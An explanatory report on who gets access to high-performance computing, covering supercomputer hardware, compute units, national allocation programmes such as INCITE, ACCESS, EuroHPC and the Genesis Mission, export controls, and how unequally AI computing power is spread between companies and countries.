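# Who may use high-performance computers: allocation, export controls and security rules

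## What is high-performance computing, and where can access to it be controlled?

High-performance computing (HPC) is computing on machines far more powerful than an ordinary server, nearly always many processors linked together. The biggest of these machines are called supercomputers. Meteorologists use them to forecast the weather, engineers to test aircraft designs, and governments to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) on closely related hardware. A large supercomputer costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and more people want time on it than it can serve, so somebody has to decide who may buy, rent or get time on one. Governments and computing centres make most of those decisions, for reasons ranging from scientific merit to concern that a rival could use the machine to develop missiles.

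### The parts of a supercomputer

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a useful example because its operator publishes the details. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 77 cabinets with 128 nodes each, or 9,856 nodes in all. A node is a single computer in the cluster. Each Frontier node has one general-purpose processor (CPU) and four accelerators, chips that do a narrower range of arithmetic on many numbers at once. Accelerators are usually called graphics processing units (GPUs) because most descend from chips for drawing video-game graphics. They provide nearly all of Frontier's computing power. Each one can reach 47.8 trillion high-precision operations a second, and all 39,424 together can reach about 1.9 quintillion (a quintillion is a one with eighteen zeros). The operator gives a peak of roughly 2 quintillion for the whole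 machine.

A supercomputer needs a fast network between its computers, so a warehouse of 9,856 ordinary computers without one would not qualify. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each node a block of them. Air in one box affects the air in the boxes next to it, so after every small step of simulated time the nodes have to exchange the values at the edges of their blocks before any of them can continue. Frontier's links let each node send 100 gigabytes a second to the rest of the machine, about 800 times what a common office connection carries. With ordinary cables, the processors would spend most of their time waiting for each other. Even Frontier's links are much slower than a single GPU reading its own memory, which it does at 1,600 gigabytes a second. Each node has eight GPUs by the software's count, because each accelerator contains two.

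Users connect to the system only over the internet, through one of 17 login nodes. There they write or copy in their program and submit it as a job. Scheduling software holds the job in a queue until enough compute nodes are free, and the job writes its results to a shared storage system.

### Counting operations and hours

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine can do each second. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that has led the world ranking since June 2026, reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 quintillion operations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Eight billion people each doing one operation a second would need almost nine years to do what LineShine does in one second.

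People use "compute" to mean both the rate at which a machine performs operations and the total number it performs. A machine that runs at 1 exaflop/s for an hour performs 3,600 quintillion FLOP, and a machine half as fast reaches the same total in two hours. A legal limit on the rate therefore applies to fast machines, whatever their owners do with them, while a limit on the total applies to large jobs, including those that run for months on modest hardware. Export rules have mostly used the rate, in successive formulas called MTOPS, APP and TPP.

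Computing centres allocate time in different units. A node-hour is one hour's use of one node. *Accounting*, a guide for users of the Isambard supercomputers in Bristol, England, gives the example of a job on 5 nodes for 10 hours, which uses 50 node-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor (GPU). Each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, so one node-hour there equals 4 GPU-hours, and an award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears in the user's account as 2,500 node-hours.

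Computing centres charge a job for the resources it keeps others from using. A job on Isambard-AI that takes two of a node's four GPUs but all 288 of its CPU cores is charged for the whole node, because nobody else can use the remaining GPUs. NERSC, the US Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, California, multiplies nodes by hours and then applies two factors, one for the priority the user chose and one for the performance and scarcity of that type of node. What a node-hour provides therefore depends on the machine. A node-hour on Isambard 3, whose nodes have no GPUs, provides quite different computing resources from one on Isambard-AI, so comparing awards between centres means little without a description of the nodes.

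### Scientific supercomputers and AI data centres

Nodes, accelerators and fast links are also the basic parts of an AI data centre. Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines an AI data centre as a building or group of nearby buildings with a common owner or operator, running hardware specialised for AI. It estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

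Machines built for AI also differ from scientific machines in the precision of the numbers they use. Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits, because small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, though an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them per second.

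A supercomputer's measured speed depends on the test. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s on the TOP500 ranking's standard test, which involves solving an enormous set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. On a variant that permits lower precision, it reached 7.92 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). This 3.6-fold gain is modest because LineShine has no accelerators, only CPUs. On a third test, in which fetching data from memory takes most of the time, it reached 0.022 exaflop/s, a hundredth of its speed on the standard test.

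Epoch AI measures AI sites in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the conversion as a chip's peak 8-bit rate divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026), a profile of a site in Memphis, estimates the site's capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 2,200 quintillion 8-bit operations a second. That is a thousand times LineShine's score, but the ratio doesn't measure relative usefulness, because it compares a theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic with a measured result in 64-bit arithmetic. Electrical power is a rougher measure, but its unit is the same for both systems.

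| System | Owner or host | Capacity | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | 2.198 exaflop/s | 42 |
| El Capitan, California | US Energy Department | 1.809 exaflop/s | 30 |
| Frontier, Tennessee | US Energy Department | 1.353 exaflop/s | 25 |
| Aurora, Illinois | US Energy Department | 1.012 exaflop/s | 39 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | EuroHPC and Jülich research centre | 1.000 exaflop/s | 16 |
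| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 H100-equivalents | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 H100-equivalents | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 H100-equivalents | 636 |

The first five rows list the top five machines in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten leaders in November. The other five rows are Epoch AI's estimates from late November. Colossus 2 has about eight times the power capacity of the five public machines combined.

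Both halves of the table have gaps. Owners enter the TOP500 voluntarily, and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and a centre at the University of Illinois among those that stay out. On the private side, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The estimates are of the power a site can draw, which may be well above what it does draw. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) put the group's coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute. The figures also become outdated quickly, as Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

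Scientific centres and AI sites also differ in workload and ownership. A scientific centre runs a long queue of unrelated jobs for outside researchers. An AI company may use much of a site to train one model, then use the same chips to answer customers' questions. Governments or public bodies back all five of the fastest ranked supercomputers, though private owners, including Microsoft and the Italian oil and gas company Eni, appear lower in the top ten. The big AI sites are owned by companies and often used by other companies. Amazon owns New Carlisle, but the AI developer Anthropic uses it, and Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the software firm Cursor as well as SpaceXAI. A rule that applies only to the buyers of chips will therefore not cover some of the people who use them.

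### One machine, many uses

El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. HPC7, the newest machine of the oil company Eni, ranks sixth on the TOP500 list. The list gives the same model for both machines, with the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise design, AMD accelerators and network, though El Capitan is about three times as fast.

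They can do so because the underlying arithmetic is similar. A weather model solves the equations of fluid flow for each box in a grid. Metal flows like a fluid under the pressures inside an exploding warhead, so a weapons designer also solves flow equations over a grid, along with equations for radiation and nuclear reactions. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, after which the accelerators have to combine their corrections over fast links before the next round. Codebreaking differs because testing keys and factoring large numbers use whole-number arithmetic, so a machine's FLOP/s is a poor guide to its value for that work. But the same processors also handle whole numbers, and thousands of them can divide up the search.

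The same supercomputer can run weather forecasts or warhead simulations, and a node-hour costs the same for either. A government that blocks the sale of a supercomputer to stop weapons research also blocks the forecasts, drug studies and oil surveys that the buyer would have run on it. A centre that gives all good science access to its machine will also support work on methods with military uses. Export rules therefore often depend on who the buyer is and what the buyer intends, which an inspector can't determine by examining the hardware.

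Specialised chips make it slightly easier to restrict one use of computing without restricting others. A chip that devotes most of its silicon to 8-bit arithmetic suits AI much better than weapons simulation, so a rule aimed at that chip will leave some scientists unaffected. It will still affect others, because many scientists now want to run both AI and simulations. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* describes a machine designed for modelling, simulation and AI together.

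### From the chip factory to the result

Suppose a hydrologist wants to simulate a century of floods on a river, using a supercomputer that a public centre in her country has not yet bought. The simulation can be prevented at six points.

The first point where access can be controlled is the sale of the chips. A company such as AMD or Nvidia designs the accelerators, another company makes them, and a system builder puts them into nodes. Any of these firms can turn down an order or serve a richer customer first, and a government can forbid the sale. The second is the export of the finished machine. If the centre is abroad, the seller may need a licence from its own government before it can ship the machine.

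Once the machine is running, the hydrologist needs an account. The centre wants to know who she is and where she works, and it can say no. She also needs a grant of time, which a committee or a funding agency can refuse her simply because other proposals were better. (Centres differ on which of these steps comes first.)

Then she has to get the job to run. On Isambard, only members of a project can submit its jobs, and a job starts only if the project has enough node-hours left for it to finish. The project's leader can't limit how many node-hours each member uses. Removing a member blocks their new jobs but doesn't stop those already running, so someone has to ask the staff to stop them.

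The last point of control is the data. A user needs a username, a PIN and a one-time passcode to move files off Frontier through its transfer service. Users with medical records covered by the US privacy law HIPAA, or military technical data covered by the arms-export rules known as ITAR, must use a separate protected system. Users can also lose results they don't copy elsewhere in time, because Frontier's main file system purges files after 90 days and Isambard keeps data only while the project is active.

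Refusals at the point of sale are few, and a decision either to sell or to refuse is hard to reverse. Once a seller has shipped a machine, it has little control over how the buyer uses it for the next five years. An operator who lets people log in keeps control and can close an account at any time. The operator also knows more about how the machine is used, because it can see the users and their jobs, while the chip seller sees only a purchase order.

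### Allocation, export control and facility security

Allocation divides scarce computer time by granting each project a fixed amount for a fixed period. The computing centre or the public body that pays for the machine decides who gets time, usually by judging whether the work is good and needs a computer of that size. In Britain, for example, government research funders award GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Managers inside AI companies also have to divide scarce chips between teams, but they answer to their employer and don't hold a public call for proposals.

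Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain places, people or uses. In the United States, the main decision-maker is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Licensing officers give little weight to scientific quality and consider mainly where the item is going, who will have it and what that person might do with it.

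Facility security involves protecting the machine and checking the people who use it. The operator checks whether applicants are who they claim to be and whether their access would put the system or other people's data at risk, often under rules from the ministry or company that owns the site.

An applicant can pass one of these tests and fail another. A committee might award the hydrologist a million node-hours based on her proposal, and the security office might then refuse her an account because of where she works. The consequences also differ in scale. If the committee rejects her proposal, she can apply again next year or try another centre. A security refusal bars her from one site. A refused export licence can keep the machine out of her country, which also denies it to every other scientist who would have used it, including those no government had reason to suspect.

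## How is time on publicly funded supercomputers shared out?

Public computing centres give away most of their computer time, usually after reviewers have judged a written proposal. Programmes differ in who may apply, who reviews proposals, and what companies must do in return.

### How national allocation began

In the early 1980s, American firms built leading supercomputers that most American academics couldn't use. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, wanted to simulate quasars but found the campus computers too small. Time reported that most of the hundred or so suitable machines belonged to private industry or were busy with Defense Department work. Smarr eventually ran the simulations on an American-made Cray 1 at a Max Planck institute in West Germany.

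The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, supplied them with up-to-date computers through the 1950s and 1960s but stopped in 1972. After that, access to powerful machines depended on which agency funded a scientist's work. Scientists with money from the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NASA still had access. In *Future of the NSF Supercomputer Centers Program*, a 1995 review for NSF, Bement, Kollman and colleagues recalled that everyone else was at a serious disadvantage, both to those scientists and to researchers abroad.

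In 1982 a panel under the mathematician Peter Lax put the case for change to NSF and the Defense Department. The Lax report called for giving researchers access to supercomputers over fast networks, along with more work on software, more training and research into new machines. NSF set up its programme in 1984, first buying time on existing computers and then founding centres of its own. In 1985 it chose Princeton, Cornell, the University of California at San Diego and Illinois, where Smarr took charge. The $200 million grant was to pay for machines at the four sites, and a network would connect about 30 other universities to them. (NSF's contracts with the centres also raised the question of which nationalities could log in, which became a dispute of its own.)

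Unlike a weapons laboratory, which can run whatever its mission requires, a centre open to every discipline has to choose between projects as different as research on tornadoes and research on quasars. The programmes below are different ways of making that choice.

### The Energy Department's three programmes

The US Energy Department divides time on Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine described earlier, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, among three programmes. INCITE, the largest, gets 60%, a programme called ALCC gets 30% and the directors of the two centres get 10%, according to INCITE's policy document (INCITE, 2024).

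INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is for projects too big to run elsewhere. Its awards are usually between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine. Anyone in the world can apply, from a university, a government laboratory or a company. Applicants don't need Energy Department funding, US citizenship or an American collaborator.

Applicants for time in 2027 could submit proposals from April 8 to June 15, 2026, according to INCITE's call. Each proposal then goes through two reviews. A panel of scientists in the field, with one primary and two secondary reviewers per proposal, judges the merit of the research, the team and the size of the request. About 10–15% of panel members work outside the United States. Meanwhile, computing specialists from both centres examine test runs to see whether the software can use thousands of nodes efficiently. A proposal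 can be rejected for poor software, but good software alone isn't enough to win an award. Promising teams that aren't ready may get a small grant of time to improve their code and try again.

A committee of the centres' managers awards the time, mainly based on the panels' rankings. When requests exceed the time available, it can cut individual awards so that more projects get a useful amount. It allocates all the available time at once, so an applicant who appeals successfully has to wait for time to become free.

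The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reported that the INCITE committee received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and made awards to 75 projects. That is a success rate of 52%, well above the quarter to a third that INCITE gives as the historical rate for new proposals. Renewals of multi-year projects may explain some of the gap. Demand for hours is probably a better guide to how competitive the program is. If ALCC's published hours are 30% of each machine, INCITE has roughly 74 million node-hours to award, and applicants asked for nearly twice that.

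Companies compete for INCITE time on the same terms as universities. Among the 2026 winners, Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora for drug research, and Type One Energy received 1.1 million on Frontier to study a fusion power plant. A company that wants to keep its results private goes through the same review but pays the full cost of its time. Everyone else gets time free, files regular progress reports and acknowledges the programme in publications. INCITE also sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, 14 of whom won awards for 2026.

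The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the Department of Energy's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research, gives the government more say over who gets time. The department's *Call for Proposals* lists three purposes: research close to the department's mission, responses to national emergencies, and bringing in new users. Outside scientists review the proposals, but the department's own programme managers choose among them, partly on responsiveness to national priorities. Universities, companies and government agencies can all apply. For the year from July 2026, the programme had an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, plus smaller amounts on two other machines. The year before, the Department of Energy (2025) awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each.

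Researchers often put off using their hours until late in the year, when many others also want to run jobs. ALCC has started taking back some unused time. Under the Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10% of its award by November 1, 2026 loses a quarter of what remains. A team that has used 20,000 of its 400,000 node-hours would lose 95,000.

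Time from the directors' share is the simplest to get. Managers at each centre accept requests all year and judge them on feasibility and strategic value. Much of this time goes to teams testing their software before they apply to INCITE.

### ACCESS and its credits

NSF's system is built for much smaller requests. ACCESS handles applications for a collection of computers, mostly at universities, and has four tiers. As ACCESS's *Project Types* sets them out, the effort of applying rises with the amount:

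| Tier | Most a project can receive | What the applicant writes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | An overview | Staff, for eligibility and suitability |
| Discover | 1,500,000 credits | One page | Staff, for eligibility and suitability |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | A few pages | Expert reviewers |
| Maximize | No general limit | Up to ten pages | Expert panel, twice a year |

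A project's leader can exchange credits for hours on different machines at published rates, and each machine's operator can approve, change or refuse the exchange. ACCESS issues half the credits at the start and the other half after a short progress report. Requests in the first three tiers usually take about two weeks.

To lead an ACCESS project, a researcher must be based in the United States, be at least a graduate student and belong to a US institution. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) tightened the affiliation rule in September 2025, so retired or self-employed scholars no longer qualify. Colleagues abroad can use a project's computing time unless security lists bar them.

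ACCESS's reviewers look at the methods, the research plan and whether the work will use the machine efficiently. If another funder has already reviewed the science and awarded a grant, they don't judge the science again. This prevents one committee from funding a project's staff while another denies it computer time because it judges the science differently.

For the largest requests, a panel of volunteer experts recommends amounts without considering how much time is available. If the recommended total is far more than the machines can provide, a formula reduces the awards, cutting large ones by more than small ones and giving priority to projects with NSF grants.

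Companies may apply but must be ready to publish, and unlike at INCITE they can't pay to keep their results confidential.

### Europe, Britain and the American AI resource

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, shares time on each of its supercomputers with the country or countries that host it. The EU regulation that governs EuroHPC ties the Union's share of the time to its share of the cost. The Union paid for half of JUPITER, in Germany, so EuroHPC allocates half of JUPITER's time and Germany allocates the rest. A German scientist can therefore apply to two committees for time on the same computer.

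EuroHPC's half of the computing time is open to universities, public bodies and companies in the EU and associated countries. Teams can get small benchmark and development grants to test and adapt their software after a mainly technical check. Big projects apply for regular or extreme-scale access, and outside scientists score them on excellence, likely impact and the quality of the plan. AI and data-intensive research has a separate access mode. Access is free for open research, and users are expected to make the results public. Companies pay for confidential commercial work, which the regulation limits to 20% of the Union's time.

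The AI Factories, centres attached to EuroHPC machines, mainly serve start-ups and small firms. In 2025 EuroHPC opened three access routes for them: Playground for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, Fast Lane for up to 50,000, and Large Scale for anything above that. Playground and Fast Lane don't require a long scientific review, because a young company can't wait half a year for an answer.

Britain's AI Research Resource combines Isambard-AI in Bristol with Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. Research funders award GPU-hours, and the government's Sovereign AI Unit has also offered larger blocks to teams working in areas the unit selected.

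The American counterpart, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), started as a pilot in January 2024. NSF leads it with other federal agencies, and companies donate some of the computing time, cloud credits and access to models. US academics, non-profit organisations and small firms with federal research grants can apply. In 2025 NSF opened a competition to choose an organisation to run a lasting version.

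### What the Genesis Mission changed

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order directing the Energy Department to join its supercomputers, data and AI models into one platform. The order also required a list of at least 20 national challenges for participating agencies to work on using the platform, and strict vetting of users. It did not specify how machine time should be divided, and INCITE's call for 2027 still offered up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora.

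The US Department of Energy published 26 challenges, from fusion energy to the electricity grid, and invited teams to compete for grants. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), small teams could receive $500,000–750,000 for nine months and large ones roughly $6–15 million over three years. US universities, national laboratories, companies and non-profits could lead teams. Foreign institutions could join but not lead, and applicants had to show that a foreign partner had abilities no American one could supply. Companies had to pay at least 20% of the cost of their part of the research. In April the department added "availability of computational resources" to the factors it could weigh in choosing winners, so it could now reject a good proposal for needing too much computing.

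E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reported that 278 projects were selected from over 5,000 applications, a success rate below 6%. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

Lux, an AMD system at Oak Ridge and the first supercomputer built for the Genesis Mission, is now running, Amir (2026) reported in November in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. StorageReview had said that Genesis-funded projects would start using it in October. Argonne is to get two more machines, Equinox and Solstice, through the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) describes the American Science Cloud, a common service through which the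 department plans to handle logins and allocations across its sites. The service could eventually matter more than Lux, because whoever runs it will be well placed to change how computing time is divided.

Lockwood, who writes about the supercomputing industry, understands that the $293 million for the grants came out of other research offices' budgets, but Darío Gil, the official in charge of the mission, disputes reports that the office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's guidance describes the money as "prior and current fiscal year funds", which fits Lockwood's view that it wasn't a new investment but doesn't settle which programmes, if any, lost funding.

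### From a grant of hours to a running job

An award gives a team the right to submit jobs to the queue, where scheduling software ranks them by priority rather than simply by order of arrival. A job's priority usually rises the longer it waits and falls if the same team has used a lot of the machine recently. Centres also add their own preferences. Frontier is meant for jobs that few other machines can run, so its scheduler treats the very largest jobs as if they had already been waiting for days.

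Before a big job can start, the scheduler has to wait for enough nodes to become free, which can leave others idle. Suppose a machine has 100 nodes, and a job on 60 of them will finish in five hours. The next job in line needs 80 nodes, so it has to wait, and 40 nodes stand idle. The scheduler can use some of them for a job further down the queue that needs 30 nodes for three hours, because that job will finish before the big one can start. This is called backfilling. A 30-node job lasting eight hours would have to wait, because it would leave only 70 nodes free when the big job was due to start. Backfilling therefore favors users who ask for short runs and estimate their length accurately.

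A team that has used up its INCITE award can still submit jobs, but at reduced priority, so the jobs run when the machine has spare capacity.

### One request, several programmes

Suppose a university group wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, on 1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct it. The total is

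6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

An H100-class GPU might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on this kind of work, around 40% of its 16-bit peak. At that rate, the job needs 1.05 × 10⁸ GPU-seconds, or about 29,000 GPU-hours. It would take just under five days on 256 GPUs if nothing went wrong. A sensible applicant would ask for more time to cover tests and failed runs.

The run is too small for INCITE. Frontier's accelerators are older and slower at 16-bit arithmetic, so this estimate assumes 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each, which puts the run at about 19,400 node-hours. INCITE directs applicants to other programs if they want less than 20% of an average award and have no special need for its machines, and 20% of even a 500,000-node-hour award is 100,000 node-hours. The directors' discretionary time suits a request of this size much better. The group could also apply to ALCC if it can tie the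 model to the Energy Department's mission, but it would have to wait for the annual call.

At ACCESS, whether an award covers the run depends on the machine's exchange rate. A full Accelerate award of 3 million credits is enough at up to about 103 credits per GPU-hour, and a Discover award is enough at up to 51. The group would get only half the credits at first, so it would need to save the half-trained model and write its progress report before finishing the run.

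In Europe, a start-up could request the same run through the Fast Lane, whose limit is some 20,000 GPU-hours more than the run needs. An academic group would use EuroHPC's AI and data-intensive mode. On Isambard-AI, which has four GPUs per node, the award would be roughly 7,300 node-hours. The run is the same in each case, but the group's nationality, employer and choice of topic determine which of these routes it can use.

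### Other ways to divide the time

Peer review is the usual method for large awards. Specialists can tell whether a simulation would answer an important question and whether a smaller computer would do. But peer review is slow and takes a lot of expert time. Someone who applied to INCITE in June 2026 can't start until January 2027. Under its rules, 143 proposals require at least 429 scientific reviews and 286 technical ones. Reviewers may also favour established teams, whose test results and track record make them look safe. INCITE has an early-career track, which suggests that ordinary ranking doesn't serve newcomers very well.

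Selling the time would be quicker, but it would favour groups with more money. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the language-model run would cost about $87,500, and the group could start as soon as it paid. A price also makes people consider whether they need the hours, which a free grant doesn't. But a drug company can outbid a hydrologist whose work might protect more people but earns nothing, and Smarr's research on quasars had no customers. Free public time also affects the commercial market, which Bement and colleagues counted among the hard issues facing the NSF centres. Charging in full for confidential work, as INCITE does, seems a reasonable compromise, because the public gets either the results or the money.

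Equal shares are easy to understand and leave no room for favouritism. Dividing INCITE's estimated 74 million node-hours among its 143 applicants would have given each about 517,000, which is enough for some serious projects. But a study of HIV that received 1.2 million would have had less than half of what it needed. Guaranteeing everyone a share would also attract more applicants, making each share smaller. With 5,000 applicants, the number Genesis attracted, each would receive under 15,000 node-hours, and a machine built for huge simulations would be used for small ones. Equal treatment works better for small allocations. ACCESS's Explore tier comes close to it, with the same limit for every eligible project and hardly any paperwork.

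A lottery has a similar appeal but keeps the awards large enough to use. It costs little to run and gives famous laboratories no advantage. In the more plausible version, reviewers first remove weak proposals, which would waste computing time, and then draw winners from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some exploratory research grants this way since 2013. For supercomputers, the method makes most sense near the cut-off, where proposals are of similar quality. It fits badly with projects that need several years of computing, since a team could lose its place halfway through by bad luck.

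Government priority is the best method in an emergency. If a new virus is spreading, researchers shouldn't have to wait for the June deadline, and ALCC's remit allows for that. Elected governments also have a fair claim to decide how public machines are used. But officials may choose fashionable subjects, or a change of government may cut off work that takes a decade. Genesis is unusual because its list of subjects is so broad. Smarr's quasars might well qualify today under the challenge "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos". But a small Genesis team has to show that AI gives it an advantage, so researchers with a conventional quasar simulation, however good, would have to seek time elsewhere.

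## How unequal is access to computing, and does public provision narrow the gap?

Public programmes allocate a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Companies own most of the rest, which they use for their own products or rent out. A researcher who needs more than their university owns has to win an award, pay a cloud company or choose a smaller project.

### Companies and governments

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses company announcements, TOP500 entries and other public records to cover about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. Each had AI chips and, when it started up, at least 1% of the leading system's performance. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The performance of the best public machines grew 1.9-fold a year,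 compared with 2.7-fold for the best company machines. Spending explains much of the difference. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, while Colossus, the older Memphis site of what is now SpaceXAI, had about $7 billion of hardware by March 2025.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one big addition could change the shares. It includes about half of Meta's computing and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true company share was probably higher than the dataset shows.

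Newer estimates count chips rather than machines. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) starts from estimated chip sales and assigns the chips to buyers using financial reports and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned another 5%, which leaves less than a quarter for everyone else. There is no separate figure for governments, but Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies are probably the most important owners in that remainder, so the public share is unlikely to have recovered.

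OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The middle estimates for five leading AI developers add up to 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's AI Index report (2026). Much of the rest runs search, advertising and cloud customers' software, so researchers could in principle rent some of it.

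### Countries

In March 2025, machines in the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and machines in China 15%. The American total was 17 times the European Union's. China's share had apparently been near 40% at the start of 2022, though they couldn't tell whether that share was real or a result of thin data.

The 5% figure for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 is based on the owner's nationality rather than the machine's location. It also leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent and chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

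*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market and found that they had AI accelerators in only 33 countries. Of the companies' 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres, 132 had accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of the 33 countries had hardware for training AI. The count covers commercial clouds, so it excludes national supercomputers.

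Having a data centre doesn't necessarily give a country control of it, so Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also ask which country the owner comes from and which country's companies supply the chips. Epoch AI lists the British company Nscale as the owner of a data centre in Sines, Portugal, and Microsoft as the user. Portugal hosts the site, but a foreign company decides who gets the computing. Nearly every country depends on American chip designers. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power and Google and Amazon for much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres.

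### Should countries build their own?

"Sovereign" computing usually means capacity that a country could keep using on its own terms if a foreign government or supplier turned against it. The case for it is strongest for essential services. A hospital system that runs on a foreign cloud could lose access in a trade dispute, and American law can oblige US cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. Sovereign computing could also give a country more bargaining power, because a regulator can more credibly threaten to exclude a foreign AI company if public services would keep working without it. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool a deliberately small amount of computing, enough to make their dependence reversible.

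The main objections are cost and continued dependence on suppliers. The Tony Blair Institute argues that no country can be fully self-sufficient in AI, and a government that fills its own data centre with Nvidia chips will still need Nvidia for the next generation of chips. Sellers have an interest in playing this down. Nvidia's chief executive says every country needs sovereign AI, and Tech Policy Press criticises the company and its cloud rivals for selling "sovereignty as a service". What Nvidia calls sovereign AI made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, though companies rather than states seem to own most of the hardware. Stanford HAI surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer, and found that these products increase domestic control but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it.

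The EU plans five "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost. The European think tank interface argues that the plan puts too much weight on computing. Another option is to accept dependence on American cloud companies and manage it politically. Vili Lehdonvirta raised this option for Britain in an Oxford Internet Institute interview, noting that even the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets with Amazon. Such dependence works only while relations with Washington are good. A modest reserve for essential services seems easier to justify than trying to match the largest companies, because all five gigafactories together would have about a third of Colossus 2's current capacity.

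### What academics can use

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at 3 out of 5 or lower, and 41% could not run a job across several nodes. Few could rent more computing, because 85% had no cloud budget. Reserving a machine with eight A100 chips (the model before the H100) from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, while owning one cost less than $200,000. The team recruited its small sample through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people with complaints may have been more willing to reply.

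Access to computing varied widely. One respondent expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100 GPUs, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had a desktop computer with four gaming graphics cards.

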